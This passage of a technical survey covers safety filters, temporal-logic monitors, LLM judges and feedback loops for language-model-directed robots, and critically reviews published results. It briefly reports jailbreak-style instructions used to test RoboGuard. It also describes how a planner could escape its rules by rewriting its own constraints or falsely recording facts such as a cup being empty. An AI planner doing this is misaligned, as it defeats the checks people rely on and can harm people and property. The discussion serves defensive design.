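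The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone where a simulated car went 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks' disagreement stayed low until the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter compares each predicted latent state with the one computed from the next camera image. It draws a ball around the next prediction, with a radius based on recent errors, and uses the lowest value of $V$ inside the ball. When the predictions get worse, the ball grows and the filter intervenes earlier.

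They tested this by replaying recorded motions in 480 runs on a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. When the camera images arrived late, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other filters. In a simulated task with a vase, Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures when conditions differed from training, but the arm often stalled.

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With their settings for the real arm, the limit is 45 percent of time steps, plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer, and it holds in at least 75 percent of runs. This limit is loose, and it applies to prediction errors, not to the number of dropped tomatoes. It also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the recorded ones. Cao and Bansal note that the filter can break this assumption, because its recovery motions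 may be missing from the recordings.

### A worked case: *Pixels to Proofs*

The strongest probability statement comes from Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*. Their system plans its own motions instead of correcting another policy's commands. It first learns a latent state and a world model from images. On held-out recordings, it then measures the difference $e$ between each predicted latent state and the actual one, and scores it as

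$$r = e^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}e.$$

Another network produces the matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how large an error to expect in each direction. Conformal prediction sets a limit $q$ on the score, so the possible errors at each step form an ellipsoid.

To cover a plan of $T$ steps with a total failure probability of $\delta$, the system allows a failure probability of $\delta/T$ per step. For 95 percent coverage over 40 steps, this is 0.125 percent per step, and the designer needs at least 799 held-out transitions to get a finite limit. The planner adds up the ellipsoids along the path, after allowing for the feedback that pulls the robot back toward the plan, to form a tube of latent states. It accepts a path only if the whole tube lies where a classifier detects no violation and the training data are dense enough.

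The theorem states that

$$P\big(s_k \in \mathcal{R}_k \text{ for } k = 0,\dots,T\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $s_k$ is the actual latent state and $\mathcal{R}_k$ the tube at step $k$. (The full theorem also covers the robot's commands.) The probability is thus that the latent state stays in the tube for one plan. It is not the probability that the robot avoids harm, because the classifier can be wrong about what lies in the tube. Nath and colleagues calibrate the classifier separately, so that it passes at most a chosen share of violating images, and this error is not part of $\delta$. The planner also searches for paths that the classifier accepts, so it may find the classifier's mistakes more often than a random sample of images would.

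The theorem assumes that the error score at each step is exchangeable with the scores from the held-out recordings. Nath and colleagues try to ensure this by recording runs with many different starts and goals. The assumption could still fail if an object is heavier, the lighting is different, or the planner takes the robot through states that are rare in the recordings. The theorem also requires the ellipsoids on the planned path to be large enough for the path the robot actually takes, and it uses a linear approximation for deviations from the plan.

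The simulated tests covered 35 starts and goals per task. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal without breaking the limit.

| Limit | With tubes | Same planner without tubes | Latent reachability filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a joint within a range of angles | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Keep the gripper below 9 cm | 94% | 28% | 0% |
| Keep a rope away from an obstacle | 89% | 61% | 37% |

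With tubes, the robot broke a limit only in the gripper task, in about 6 percent of runs. But even zero violations in 35 runs would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 8 percent. All three limits are geometric and their labels came from the simulator, so a designer could have written them as formulas. On real arms, the researchers tested only planning without safety limits. Planning took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per step, which is too slow for a hand that has to react to a moving person.

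### Writing the constraint or learning it

A written constraint is the better choice when the robot can measure the relevant quantities and somebody can write the function. People can inspect it and change a distance in it in a minute. Tabbara and colleagues needed three to five days on a high-end graphics card to train one filter. A written constraint's safety proof also applies directly to the robot's motion, as long as the model and the measurements are right.

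A constraint is worth learning from data when people can recognize the harm but can't describe how it comes about. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) considers latent filters indispensable as practical safeguards for liquids and soft objects, even without strict guarantees. The designer also needs recordings of the failure, since the world model can't predict an outcome that is missing from its training data. It is easy to record 150 Skittles spills, but no one can stage injuries such as scalding a toddler. For such harms, a simulator may supply the examples, or the designer can write a stricter rule than necessary, such as keeping hot liquids a meter away from people. A similar rule for the candy bag, such as lifting it only by the open end, would forbid many motions that the latent filter allows.

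A robot can use both kinds of filter, but the learned one should run first and the barrier filter last, because the learned safety policy does not account for cupboards and could swing the arm into one. The barrier filter may change a motion that was keeping the candy in the bag, so the designer accepts an occasional spill to avoid a collision.

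## Checking the plan before the robot moves

A robot can leave a burner on under a kettle while it fetches a book from the living room, even if every movement it makes is safe. A motion filter won't correct this because the fault lies in the order of the steps. But the fault is visible in the plan, so software can look for it before the robot moves. The software can check the plan against formal rules, use another model to evaluate it, or test whether the robot can physically carry out each step.

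### A rule about order

*Linear temporal logic* is a notation for statements about sequences. In this notation, "never leave the room while the hob is on" becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{hob on} \rightarrow \text{robot in kitchen}).$$

The **G** stands for "globally" and means "at every step", and the arrow means "if … then". The formula means that at every step of the plan, if the hob is on, the robot must be in the kitchen.

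Software turns the formula into a *monitor*, a small machine that reads the plan one step at a time and tracks whether the rule still holds. Suppose the plan is to fill the kettle, switch on the hob, fetch the book, come back and switch off the hob. At the third step the hob is on and the robot is outside the kitchen, so the monitor enters a "violated" state that no later step can undo. A plan that switches off the hob before fetching the book passes.

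A robot that switched on the hob and stayed beside it forever would also pass. To prevent this, the designer can add

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{hob on} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\ \text{hob off}),$$

where **F**, for "finally", means "now or at some later step". A monitor can't reject a plan halfway through for breaking this rule, because the robot might still switch off the hob. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, handle such rules by allowing an action as long as some continuation could still satisfy them. When the planner declares the task finished, the rules must actually be satisfied. Under the rule "You must close the fridge if you have ever opened it", the robot may open the fridge but may not finish while it is open.

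In this system, a language model translates the rules from English, and a person who can read the notation checks each formula, which takes care. Yang and colleagues translate "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" as "the pie is not grabbed *until* the salmon is in the freezer". In standard temporal logic, "until" also requires the second event to happen eventually. A plan in which the robot touches neither the pie nor the fish would therefore fail at the end, although the English sentence allows it. The translation also changes "fridge" to "freezer", though this may just be the simulator's name for it.

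### Formulas written for the scene

Someone still has to think of each rule. RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) present in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, reduces this work by requiring only general rules from the designer. The main tests used three: respect privacy, don't harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. GPT-4o receives these rules, a list of the robot's functions, and a map of the regions and objects around it, and writes formulas for that particular place. If the map shows a construction area, for example, a formula can forbid the robot to go there. GPT-4o never receives the user's instruction, so the wording of the instruction can't influence the formulas.

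The software combines the formulas into one monitor and uses it to check the plan. If the plan fails, the robot follows the safety formulas alone, so one bad step can make it abandon the whole plan. A theorem guarantees that the robot's actions satisfy the formulas regardless of what the planner proposed, but not that the formulas are right.

The researchers tested RoboGuard on a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner, mainly using harmful instructions worded to get past the planner's own refusals. In simulation, the robot carried out unsafe plans in 92.3 percent of cases without RoboGuard and 2.3 percent with it. On a real robot, with 35 instructions, the figures were 100 percent and zero. RoboGuard did not block any of the harmless tasks in either setting. These tests don't show how often RoboGuard would catch a planner's mistake, such as leaving a hob on.

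The remaining failures came from missing or incorrect formulas. In some scenes, for example, GPT-4o had to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. It wrote better formulas when it first reasoned through each rule in writing. Without that step, the share of unsafe plans in a set of office scenes rose from 4.3 to 12.8 percent, and to 25.7 percent when the researchers also made its output more random.

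RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one run on the real robot, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard had no formula about them. When the robot found a person, RoboGuard added a formula that kept the robot from driving to that person's location. The hob is harder to handle because an object detector may detect it but not whether it is lit. RoboGuard's formulas refer to the robot's own actions, so one of them could forbid leaving the kitchen between "switch on hob" and "switch off hob". That formula would never apply if a person lit the hob before the robot arrived.

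### Replacing an action

A monitor can only accept or reject, whereas a *shield* replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one. Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026), in *SafeTap*, built one for a simulated four-legged robot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates a command such as "trot slowly and turn left" into 17 bits that encode the gait, speed, turning direction and posture. Another 20 bits describe the terrain, slope, obstacles, wind and battery. One rule is

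$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{terrain slippery} \rightarrow \text{speed} \le 3),$$

on a speed scale from 0 to 15. Another requires the robot to return to a walk at some point after a disturbance.

The shield must always have a permitted action available. To ensure this, the software treats the problem as a game before the robot runs. In the game, the surroundings may change in any way the designer considers possible, such as from flat to slippery ground, and the shield must have a response to every sequence of changes. This method resembles the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation of states from which the robot can still avoid failure, but it uses discrete steps and includes rules about order.

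If no such shield exists, the designer finds out in advance. Suppose the designer adds "leave the kitchen immediately when the alarm sounds" to the hob rule. If the alarm sounds while the hob is on, the robot can't obey both rules, so the designer has to allow time to turn off the hob or give one rule priority.

Rodríguez and Sánchez ran 480 scenarios of 20 seconds each. Without the shield, the robot broke the rules 495 times when a person gave the commands and 560 times when a language model did. With the shield, it never broke them. But the paper appears to count only violations of the shield's own rules, so the absence of violations, as in the work of Brunke and colleagues, doesn't show that the rules are sufficient. The guarantee also depends on limits on the surroundings, such as the slope changing by at most two levels per step.

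The shield takes about 0.1 milliseconds per step, which is plausible for a table lookup. The paper also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates a command in 3.6 milliseconds on average. That is implausibly fast for a large model on a remote server, so the claim that the whole system fits into a 20-millisecond control cycle is doubtful.

### Rules in ordinary language

A vision-language model can also apply a rule directly to a camera image, without a formula. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's work on sets of such rules, called constitutions. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen unattended with the stove on. Gemini 1.5 Pro received the image, the instruction and the rules. It classified the instruction as a violation, citing a general rule about hazards involving fire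 or electricity that does not mention stoves, and suggested turning off the stove first.

The researchers generated many of the rules automatically. Their software started from photographs of real homes and offices, added a hazard such as a chainsaw on a table, and had a model propose good and bad instructions along with rules against the bad ones. They also used hospital injury reports. With the best constitution, the judgments matched the desired answers in 84.3 percent of cases. Automatic revision raised another constitution's match rate from 68.7 to 80.6 percent.

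At 84.3 percent accuracy, about one judgment in six is still wrong. The same process also produced the rules and many of the test questions, so performance may be worse in situations that this process rarely produces.

Sermanet and colleagues found that long, detailed constitutions work better when the underlying model is compromised, whereas very short ones rely more on the model being well aligned. They don't recommend one constitution for every robot, because laws and customs differ. People without training in logic can read and edit the rules, which is an advantage. But a model may interpret "address potential hazards" differently from one kitchen to the next, while a monitor applies a formula the same way every time.

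### A second model as judge

*Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) describes SAFER, a system that separates planning from safety review. One language model writes a plan for a team of robots. A second model checks the plan against a list of safety rules and comments on it, and the first model then revises the plan. Typical faults are a drone that lands on a counter where an arm is still working, and an arm that picks something up without ever putting it down.

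Another language model counted violations of 15 criteria in the final plans for 40 tasks. The researchers report that SAFER produced 47 percent fewer violations with GPT-4o, and 77.5 percent fewer with DeepSeek-r1, a model trained to reason at length, than GPT-4o did without a reviewer. The reported averages imply about 35 violations per task for GPT-4o alone, 18 for SAFER with GPT-4o and 8 for SAFER with DeepSeek-r1. Because the baseline used GPT-4o, much of the larger reduction may come from using a different model rather than from the review.

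The remaining numbers are also strangely high. With GPT-4o, the reviewed plans averaged about 15 steps and 18 violations, more than one per step. Either the plans were still poor or the counting model was very strict, and the paper has no human ratings to show which.

SAFER's more useful idea may be to connect the plan review to the motion filter. The reviewer also writes constraints such as "Robot 1 manipulator must stay away from users", and software turns them into control barrier functions (CBFs), some of which apply only during certain steps. In a demonstration with two real arms, one arm moved back when a person approached and later completed its task. Motion-capture cameras tracked the person's helmet and the objects, so the demonstration avoided most of the perception problems a robot would face in a home.

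Choi and colleagues' EMBGuard judges one step at a time. It receives an image and a proposed action, such as "water the plant", decides whether the action is risky, and names the type of risk and its cause. Watering is risky if a power strip lies below the plant, but moving the strip is safe, and so is watering when there is no strip. The model therefore can't succeed just by recognizing dangerous objects. The researchers trained versions with 2 and 4 billion parameters on 15,100 pairs of images and actions.

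EMBGuard learned this distinction only partly. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 58.3 to 71.2 percent on generated images and from 47.3 to 54.3 percent on 329 real photographs. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 58.4 percent on the photographs. On a smaller sample with equal numbers of risky and safe cases, where guessing would give 50 percent, EMBGuard scored 50.5 percent and people scored 85.6 percent.

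Many of the errors are false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 83.3 percent of the safe cases as risky. Even a much lower rate would be a problem for long plans. If a judge wrongly stops 10 percent of safe steps, and its errors are independent, the chance that a safe plan of 20 steps gets through is

$$0.9^{20} = 12\%.$$

In simulated household tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 88 percent of the risky steps, but only 22 percent of its alarms were correct. Choi and colleagues report that EMBGuard raised fewer false alarms but missed more risks.

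The general-purpose models also tended to predict easily seen hazards, such as fire and sharp objects, and to miss crushing, contamination and chemicals. EMBGuard's predictions were more balanced. A warning also needs a correct explanation, because a planner given a wrong explanation may fix the wrong thing. Planners chose a suitable precaution 90.4 percent of the time when both the risk type and the cause were correct, and 28.4 percent when both were wrong.

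The 4-billion-parameter version of EMBGuard takes about 0.7 seconds per decision on a workstation graphics card, which is fast enough for a planner that starts a new step every few seconds. But EMBGuard needs a description of the action in words, so it can't check the motion commands of a vision-language-action model (VLA). It also can't detect a hazard outside the camera's view, such as a lit stove. The researchers did not test it on a physical robot.

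### Typed tool calls

A plan may also be impossible to carry out because the cup is out of reach or the arm would hit a bottle on the way. Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs for Safe and Trustworthy Robotic Manipulation*, check for this before the arm moves. Their planner, Claude Sonnet 4, can't specify positions or paths. It can only call a few functions, such as one that picks up a named object. Each function accepts only certain types of input. For pouring, the software checks that:

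- every required field is present and has the right type;
- the tilt and duration are within fixed limits;
- the target is an object that the cameras have found.

A valid call then goes to MoveIt, a widely used motion-planning program. For "pick", MoveIt searches for a motion within the arm's reach that approaches, grasps and lifts the object without a collision. The software replays the complete motion in a 3D model of the scene and sends it to the arm only if it passes this check.

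The software also fixes the order of steps, so for a clear pouring instruction the language model identifies the containers and the sequence is always pick, move, pour, place. If there are two cups and the instruction doesn't specify which to use, the model may examine the scene or ask the user, but it can't move the arm until it has identified the right one.

Hong and colleagues tested four pouring tasks on a real robot arm, ten times each. The system succeeded in 72.5 percent of trials, compared with 47.5 percent when the language model chose the order of steps itself and 50 percent for a fixed script. The script did better than the system on the easiest task (90 percent versus 80) but worse on the hardest (10 percent versus 60). Without retries after failed attempts, the system's success rate fell to 25 percent. The researchers didn't test the system without its reach and collision check,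 so the results don't show how many collisions the check prevented.

In a separate test with fruit, the system succeeded in nine of ten trials. In the tenth, the arm hit something while reaching for the fruit because the software had misjudged an object's position near the edge of the camera's view. The planned motion was collision-free only in the software's model of the scene. A small error can be enough to cause such a collision. The camera's orientation was accurate to one or two degrees, and a two-degree error shifts the estimated position of an object one meter away by 3.5 cm.

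The check also doesn't test whether an action is sensible. Hong and colleagues' pouring function can take any object in the scene as its target. If the cameras have found a laptop, a call to pour water onto it could have valid inputs and a collision-free path. A designer who anticipated this problem could prevent it by accepting only containers as targets.

### Faults that get past the checks

The table applies the checks to several faults in the kettle task.

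| Fault in the plan | Temporal formula | Judging model | Typed call and motion check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot lights the hob and leaves | Caught if the rule exists | Caught if the model recognizes the danger | Missed |
| Person lit the hob earlier, robot leaves | Caught if a sensor reports the burner | Caught if the burner is in view and looks lit | Missed |
| Robot pours water onto a laptop | Caught if the rule exists | Probably caught | Missed unless targets must be containers |
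| Cup is out of reach | Missed | Unreliable | Caught if the cup's position is right |
| Kettle contains descaling acid | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Like other layers of protection, these checks need to fail independently of the planner. Suppose 5 percent of plans are dangerous and a judge misses 20 percent of dangerous plans. If its misses are unrelated to the planner's mistakes, 1 percent of all plans are dangerous and get through. If the judge tends to miss the same dangers as the planner, as many as 5 percent could get through. This is a concern for SAFER, which can use GPT-4o as both planner and reviewer, and for RoboGuard, whose tests used GPT-4o to write both the plans and the formulas. Using a different model for the check might reduce the overlap, but it would not correct errors in a map that both models use.

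Because the facts can change after a plan has passed, the software should also update the scene and repeat the check before each step.

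## Telling the planner what the filter changed

A plan can pass every check and still go wrong once the arm moves, for example because somebody has put a box in its path. The filter then changes the motor commands. A barrier filter needs no information from the planner and sends none back, so unless the designer adds a way to report the change, the planner continues as if the robot were following its plan.

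### Stalling and deflection

Suppose the gripper from the barrier example has to fetch a cup directly behind a carton, and the policy keeps commanding 0.60 m/s toward the cup. Three seconds after passing 0.30 m, the gripper is half a millimeter from its 0.10 m limit and moving at 1 mm/s, and it stays just short of the limit as long as the command repeats. The filter is working as designed, and the only sign of trouble is that the step never finishes. Some of Feng and colleagues' runs with vague warnings failed in a similar way.

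If there is room to get past the obstacle, the filter may push the arm aside instead, and the policy has to continue from wherever the arm ends up. With AEGIS, the arm may end up higher than it usually was in the training data. From there, according to *VLSA*, the policy may behave erratically and fail to get back to the task. The paper calls this a safety-induced distribution shift and proposes adding such positions to the training data.

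The paper doesn't measure how many failures have this cause, and its results are mixed. In the Long suite with full motion, the filter lowered the success rate and lengthened the average run from 421 to 455 control steps, as one would expect if the arm was getting lost. But when the arm could move its hand but not turn it, the filter raised success in the same suite from 35.8 to 43.8 percent.

### When the whole route is blocked

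A filter that looks for the smallest change works poorly when a constraint blocks the entire route. If a robot arm was going to pass to the left of an obstacle and the left side is now closed, it has to pass on the right, and no small change to the original path will produce that route. In *Latent Barrier Steering*, Zhang, Li and da Silva (2026) measured how much this matters. They trained planners on demonstrations that reached the same goal by several routes, then added forbidden regions that the planners had never encountered. The tests covered a point moving in a plane, a maze, and the planned path of a robot arm's hand.

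Without a filter, the paths reached the goal in 50 to 100 percent of runs but were safe in at most 38 percent. With three existing filters that correct the path point by point, at least 98 percent of runs were safe, but only 0 to 53 percent reached the goal. Latent Barrier Steering kept every run safe and reached the goal in 82 to 100 percent.

It does this by choosing the route before correcting the path. In these planners, a list $z$ of at most four numbers determines the general course, and similar lists produce similar paths. The software computes the safety margin $b_k(z)$ at each point $k$ of the path and combines the margins into

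$$m(z) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_k e^{-\beta\,(b_k(z)-\delta)},$$

where $\delta$ is a buffer and $\beta$ a positive constant. This is a smooth, slightly pessimistic version of the smallest margin on the path after subtracting the buffer. With 100 points and $\beta = 100$ per meter, it is at most 4.6 cm too low. The software changes $z$ to raise $m$, and an ordinary barrier filter then corrects what is left.

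Both stages are necessary. In tests with one of the three sets of forbidden regions, 80 to 90 percent of runs were unsafe when only the first stage, which changes the route, was used. With only the second stage, which corrects the path, 0 to 53 percent of runs reached the goal. The first stage seldom found a route that met the full buffered margin, but it got close enough for the second stage to correct the path.

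Generating many paths and keeping the one with the largest margin didn't work in these tests. With 64 candidates, the robot reached the goal in 36 percent of the arm runs and in none of the other runs, because the safest paths tended to be too conservative to complete the task. A designer who asks a language model for several plans should therefore not rank them by clearance alone.

The guarantee in Latent Barrier Steering covers only the planned path. For the arm, this is the path of the hand, so the elbow could still hit something. The method also has no language model, so applying the result to a language-directed robot is only an inference, though a plausible one. The planner can choose between left and right, or decide to move the obstacle first, while the filter makes small corrections. To make these choices, the planner has to know that its first choice is blocked.

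### The feedback procedure

A report to the planner involves seven steps:

1. **Detect a lasting intervention.** Brief corrections need no report. The software can look for a period in which the filter changes every command and the robot makes little progress toward the goal of the current step. Measuring progress instead of speed also catches an arm that is moving in the wrong direction.
2. **Name the constraint and the object.** A quadratic program (QP) solver can return a number for each constraint, called a multiplier, which is zero unless that constraint affected the command. The software needs a table that links each constraint to a rule and an object.
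3. **Report the lost progress.** The message compares the commanded motion with the actual motion and describes the robot's present state, including what it is holding.
4. **Request a new plan.** The request includes the earlier failures, so that the planner can avoid repeating them.
5. **Check the new plan** in the same way as the first one, using the current scene.
6. **Limit the retries.**
7. **Use a fallback or ask a person** when the limit is reached.

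The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. An arm is carrying a cup of water to a coaster on the far side of a laptop. The rule "no water above the laptop" forbids a column with a radius of 20 cm, which includes an allowance for the width of the cup. The cup starts 30 cm from the column's axis, the coaster is 30 cm from the axis on the opposite side, and the policy commands 20 cm/s straight toward it. With $\alpha = 2$, the log reads:

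| Time | Commanded speed | Speed after the filter | Distance to the column | Motion in the last second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 cm/s | 20 cm/s | 10.0 cm | – |
| 1 s | 20 cm/s | 2.7 cm/s | 1.4 cm | 8.6 cm |
| 2 s | 20 cm/s | 0.4 cm/s | 0.2 cm | 1.2 cm |

The designer has set the software to report any intervention that lasts two seconds and leaves the arm with less than 10 percent of its commanded motion in the last second. At two seconds the figure is 6 percent, so the software stops the arm and sends this message:

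> Blocked step: carry cup to coaster, straight path.
> Constraint: no water above laptop. The planner cannot change this rule.
> Forbidden region: column around the laptop's center, radius 20 cm.
> Progress: 1.2 cm of 20 cm in the last second, 50 cm remaining.
> State: cup upright in the gripper, arm stationary.
> Retries left: 3.

The planner proposes to back up to the starting point, move to a spot 25 cm to the side of the laptop's center, and continue from there to the coaster. This looks safe because 25 is more than 20. But the arm travels in straight lines, and a line from the starting point to a spot $y$ centimeters to the side passes the axis at a distance of

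$$\frac{30\,y}{\sqrt{30^2+y^2}}.$$

For $y = 25$ this is 19.2 cm, which is inside the column. The check rejects the plan and returns that number. The planner then proposes $y = 40$, which keeps the cup at least 24 cm from the axis. The new route is 100 cm long instead of 60, and at 20 cm/s the filter doesn't intervene.

### Experiments with feedback

Yang and colleagues built an early version of this procedure into their Safety Chip, the system that checks plans against temporal formulas. The monitor blocks any action that would break a rule. A language model then explains the violation, using the rules in English, the blocked action, and the facts that the action would have changed. The planner receives this explanation as an error message and chooses another action.

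GPT-4 planned 20 simulated household tasks, each with one to five rules. Given the rules in its instructions, it followed them in 62 percent of runs. With the Safety Chip and expert-checked rules, it followed them in every run and completed 98 percent of the tasks. On a real four-legged robot with up to ten rules, 34 percent of runs were safe with the instructions alone, compared with 100 percent with the Safety Chip. The robot completed 98 percent of the tasks in both cases.

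The safety record is perfect because the monitor blocks every violation it detects, so the record doesn't show whether the messages helped. Yang and colleagues argue that a planner told only that its action was blocked will probably choose a similar one next. This is reasonable, but they didn't test a version that blocks actions without explaining why.

*LLM3* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared planning with and without information about why a step failed. GPT-4 Turbo planned how a simulated arm should pack boxes into a basket, including the position of each box. A motion planner tested each step, and GPT-4 Turbo could try up to 20 times. In one version, it was told whether a failed position was out of reach or caused a collision, and with which object. In the other, it tried again without this information.

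The researchers tested two ways of replanning, revising the old plan or starting afresh, with ten attempts each. The table combines the two and leaves out one condition that appears twice in the paper with identical results.

| Packing task | Solved with feedback | Solved without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Few or small boxes | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Medium load | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Full load, small basket | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
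| Full load, medium basket partly out of reach | 15 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Full load, large basket partly out of reach | 11 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

The total is 79 of 100 with feedback and 57 of 100 without it, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Feedback also reduced the number of model calls in every condition. In a separate test with a fixed order of steps, choosing positions at random took 110 tries on average, while the language model took 10.8 without feedback and 7.9 with it. Most of that improvement came from the model's ability to judge where boxes fit, even without feedback.

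In newer work, Hong and colleagues turn their pouring robot's failures into short standard messages, such as one for an unreachable target, and the system then retries or asks the user. Success fell sharply without retries, but this is weak evidence that the messages are valuable. Many of the failures were temporary, and the robot could often recover by trying another grasp or path, which doesn't require the language model to understand what went wrong.

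Wang, Deng and colleagues tested whether a language model uses logged data that a user contradicts. In their driving simulation, the user claimed that an icy road was dry. The true friction coefficient was between 0.3 and 0.4, and by the end of the first run the software had estimated it at about 0.35. Each language model then received the log and the same false claim, and gave a starting estimate for the second run. GPT-4o-mini lowered its estimate from 0.82 to 0.58 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.90 to 0.56, but DeepSeek-Chat only went from 0.90 to 0.84. The car still stayed in its lane in every second run, and the software again corrected the estimate while driving. A planner can therefore largely ignore an accurate report, so the filter has to work regardless of how the planner responds.

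There is little controlled evidence that feedback helps the planner. *LLM3* has the clearest comparison, but its failures came from a motion planner before the robot moved. None of these experiments used a safety filter to stop a robot mid-motion and then compared a planner that was told the reason with one that was only asked to try again. That comparison would need the same number of retries in both groups, because retrying alone can help a great deal.

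### Choosing a fallback

When the retries run out, the robot needs a fallback, because standing still can be unsafe, for example if it is holding a boiling kettle. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) present FORTRESS, which prepares fallback destinations while the robot is working normally. They tested it mainly on drones, which can't simply stop and switch off.

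A person or a language model first describes a general strategy, such as landing on an empty flat roof. From time to time, a vision-language model marks matching places in the camera image, and the software stores their positions. Another model lists possible hazards in the surroundings, such as high temperature or being near a person.

The software then has to recognize these dangers quickly. A text-embedding model converts each danger and each description of what is near a location into a list of numbers. The software treats a location as unsafe if its description is closer to a danger than nearly all descriptions of known safe scenes are. It can therefore treat a ladder as safe and a person on a ladder as unsafe, even though the robot has never seen a ladder accident.

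When a monitor raises an alarm, the software plans a path to a stored destination that avoids collisions and unsafe locations. If it finds no such path, it tries the next destination. It can also record which danger ruled out each rejected destination, which helps a person who has to take over.

Preparing in advance saves a lot of time. On the drone, finding destinations took 5.8 seconds and listing dangers took 3.7 to 15.7 seconds, depending on the model. After an alarm, the safety check took 0.011 seconds and planning took 1.28 seconds. A robot moving at 1 m/s would still travel 1.3 meters during the check and planning, so it needs a filter that can brake.

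Danger recognition is good but incomplete. On recordings from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, the best embedding model detected 82 percent of unsafe scenes and accepted 98 percent of safe ones. Two other embedding models detected only 59 and 51 percent of unsafe scenes. OpenAI's o3-mini, which judged each scene directly, detected 95 percent and accepted 80 percent. Ganai and colleagues prefer the embedding method because it averages higher on the two figures (90 percent against 87) and is much faster. When a robot is choosing where to put a kettle, though, a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, so a slower model could check the stored destinations in advance.

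The flight tests covered only one strategy, landing on roofs, and motion-capture cameras tracked the drone. A household version could look for clear spots on the counter, away from the edge and out of a child's reach. Ganai and colleagues' method assumes that destinations stay where they are, but people clutter counters all day, so the household version would have to update these spots often.

### What can go wrong

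A false explanation can mislead the planner, as happened in Choi and colleagues' tests of warnings. The Safety Chip limits the damage because its language model only explains a violation and can't decide whether one occurred. Filling in a fixed template from the filter's log is safer still. *LLM3* does this with the results of its motion planner.

A message template can't correct a wrong rule. When Yang and colleagues skipped the expert check of the formulas, the completion rate fell from 98 to 88 percent on household tasks and from 98 to 76 percent on a simpler test about the order of visiting rooms. In these runs, a message could accurately describe a rule that nobody had intended. If the same constraint keeps stopping the robot, the software should show a person the original English sentence next to the rule.

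Wang, Han and colleagues noticed that their planner sometimes kept adjusting the step that had failed when the problem was an earlier step. For example, a misplaced box can make every position for the next box fail. They therefore ask the planner in its prompt whether earlier steps need to be undone, and include a record of previous failures. The software can also reject a plan nearly identical to a failed one.

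Error messages that cover only one rule at a time also cause retries. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the robot had to deliver a book under ten rules, and the planner needed four error messages because it received information about the rules only after breaking them. A better message lists every rule that applies to the rest of the task.

Some tasks have no permitted solution. Yang and colleagues tested the Safety Chip on three tasks that contradicted their own rules, and it aborted all three without breaking a rule. The number of plans the planner may try still needs a fixed limit, because software can't always prove that a task is impossible. If each new plan has a 40 percent chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.6^3 = 78$ percent with three tries and 92 percent with five. If the planner keeps making the same mistake, extra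 tries only waste time, so a limit of three to five seems sensible.

A new plan can take seconds, and a hand moving at 0.50 m/s covers 2 meters in four seconds. The filter must therefore keep running while the planner computes, and the robot should wait somewhere it can safely remain. Hong and colleagues' robot returns to a preset, collision-checked pose between risky stages. Without this step, its success rate fell from 72.5 to 40 percent because the arm more often reached positions from which it couldn't continue. An arm holding a full cup must also keep the cup level on the way there. Each message should include the time its measurements were taken, and the software should discard a plan if the scene has changed in a way that affects it.

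**A planner that edits its own constraints.** The easiest way to get past a rule is to delete it. Wang, Deng and colleagues deliberately let a language model rewrite the safe set between runs, so that the car can adapt to what its user wants. Their safe set for staying in the lane is

$$1 - \left(\frac{e}{e_{\max}}\right)^2 \ge 0,$$

where $e$ is the distance from the center line and $e_{\max}$ the largest distance allowed. For a car 5 meters from the center, the left side is −1.8 if $e_{\max}$ is 3 meters and 0.75 if it is 10. Changing one number would make the car officially safe without moving it, and the mathematics would then enforce the wrong limit perfectly.

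A planner under pressure to finish a task should therefore be able to read the constraints but not change them. Hong and colleagues' typed tool calls come close to this, since they prevent the language model from changing the motion limits. The planner can flag a rule as wrong and send a person a request to relax it. The software can accept stricter limits without a person's approval, provided they don't make the robot's current position unsafe.

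The same restriction has to cover the facts that activate the rules. Otherwise, a planner could evade the rule about water without changing it, by falsely recording that the cup is empty or that the laptop is a tray. The software should accept a change to these facts only when a sensor or a separate vision model confirms it. The planner can still pour the water into the sink or ask somebody to move the laptop, after which the rule no longer applies.

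## Testing which hazards still get through

A filter can keep every command inside the safe set while the robot spills water on a laptop. Testing the filter alone would not reveal this, so tests must run the whole robot, with its cameras, planner, policy and filter, and record what happens to people and objects.

### Running the same tasks three times

The tester chooses tasks that cover each hazard in the kettle table, including those that no motion filter can handle. The robot runs every task from the same starting positions without a filter, with a geometric filter, and with the geometric filter plus semantic checks, such as rules about objects and a check of the plan. If a harm disappears with the geometric filter, information about shapes and distances was enough to prevent it. If it disappears only with the semantic checks, preventing it also required information about what the objects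 were. Any harm that remains gets through the whole system.

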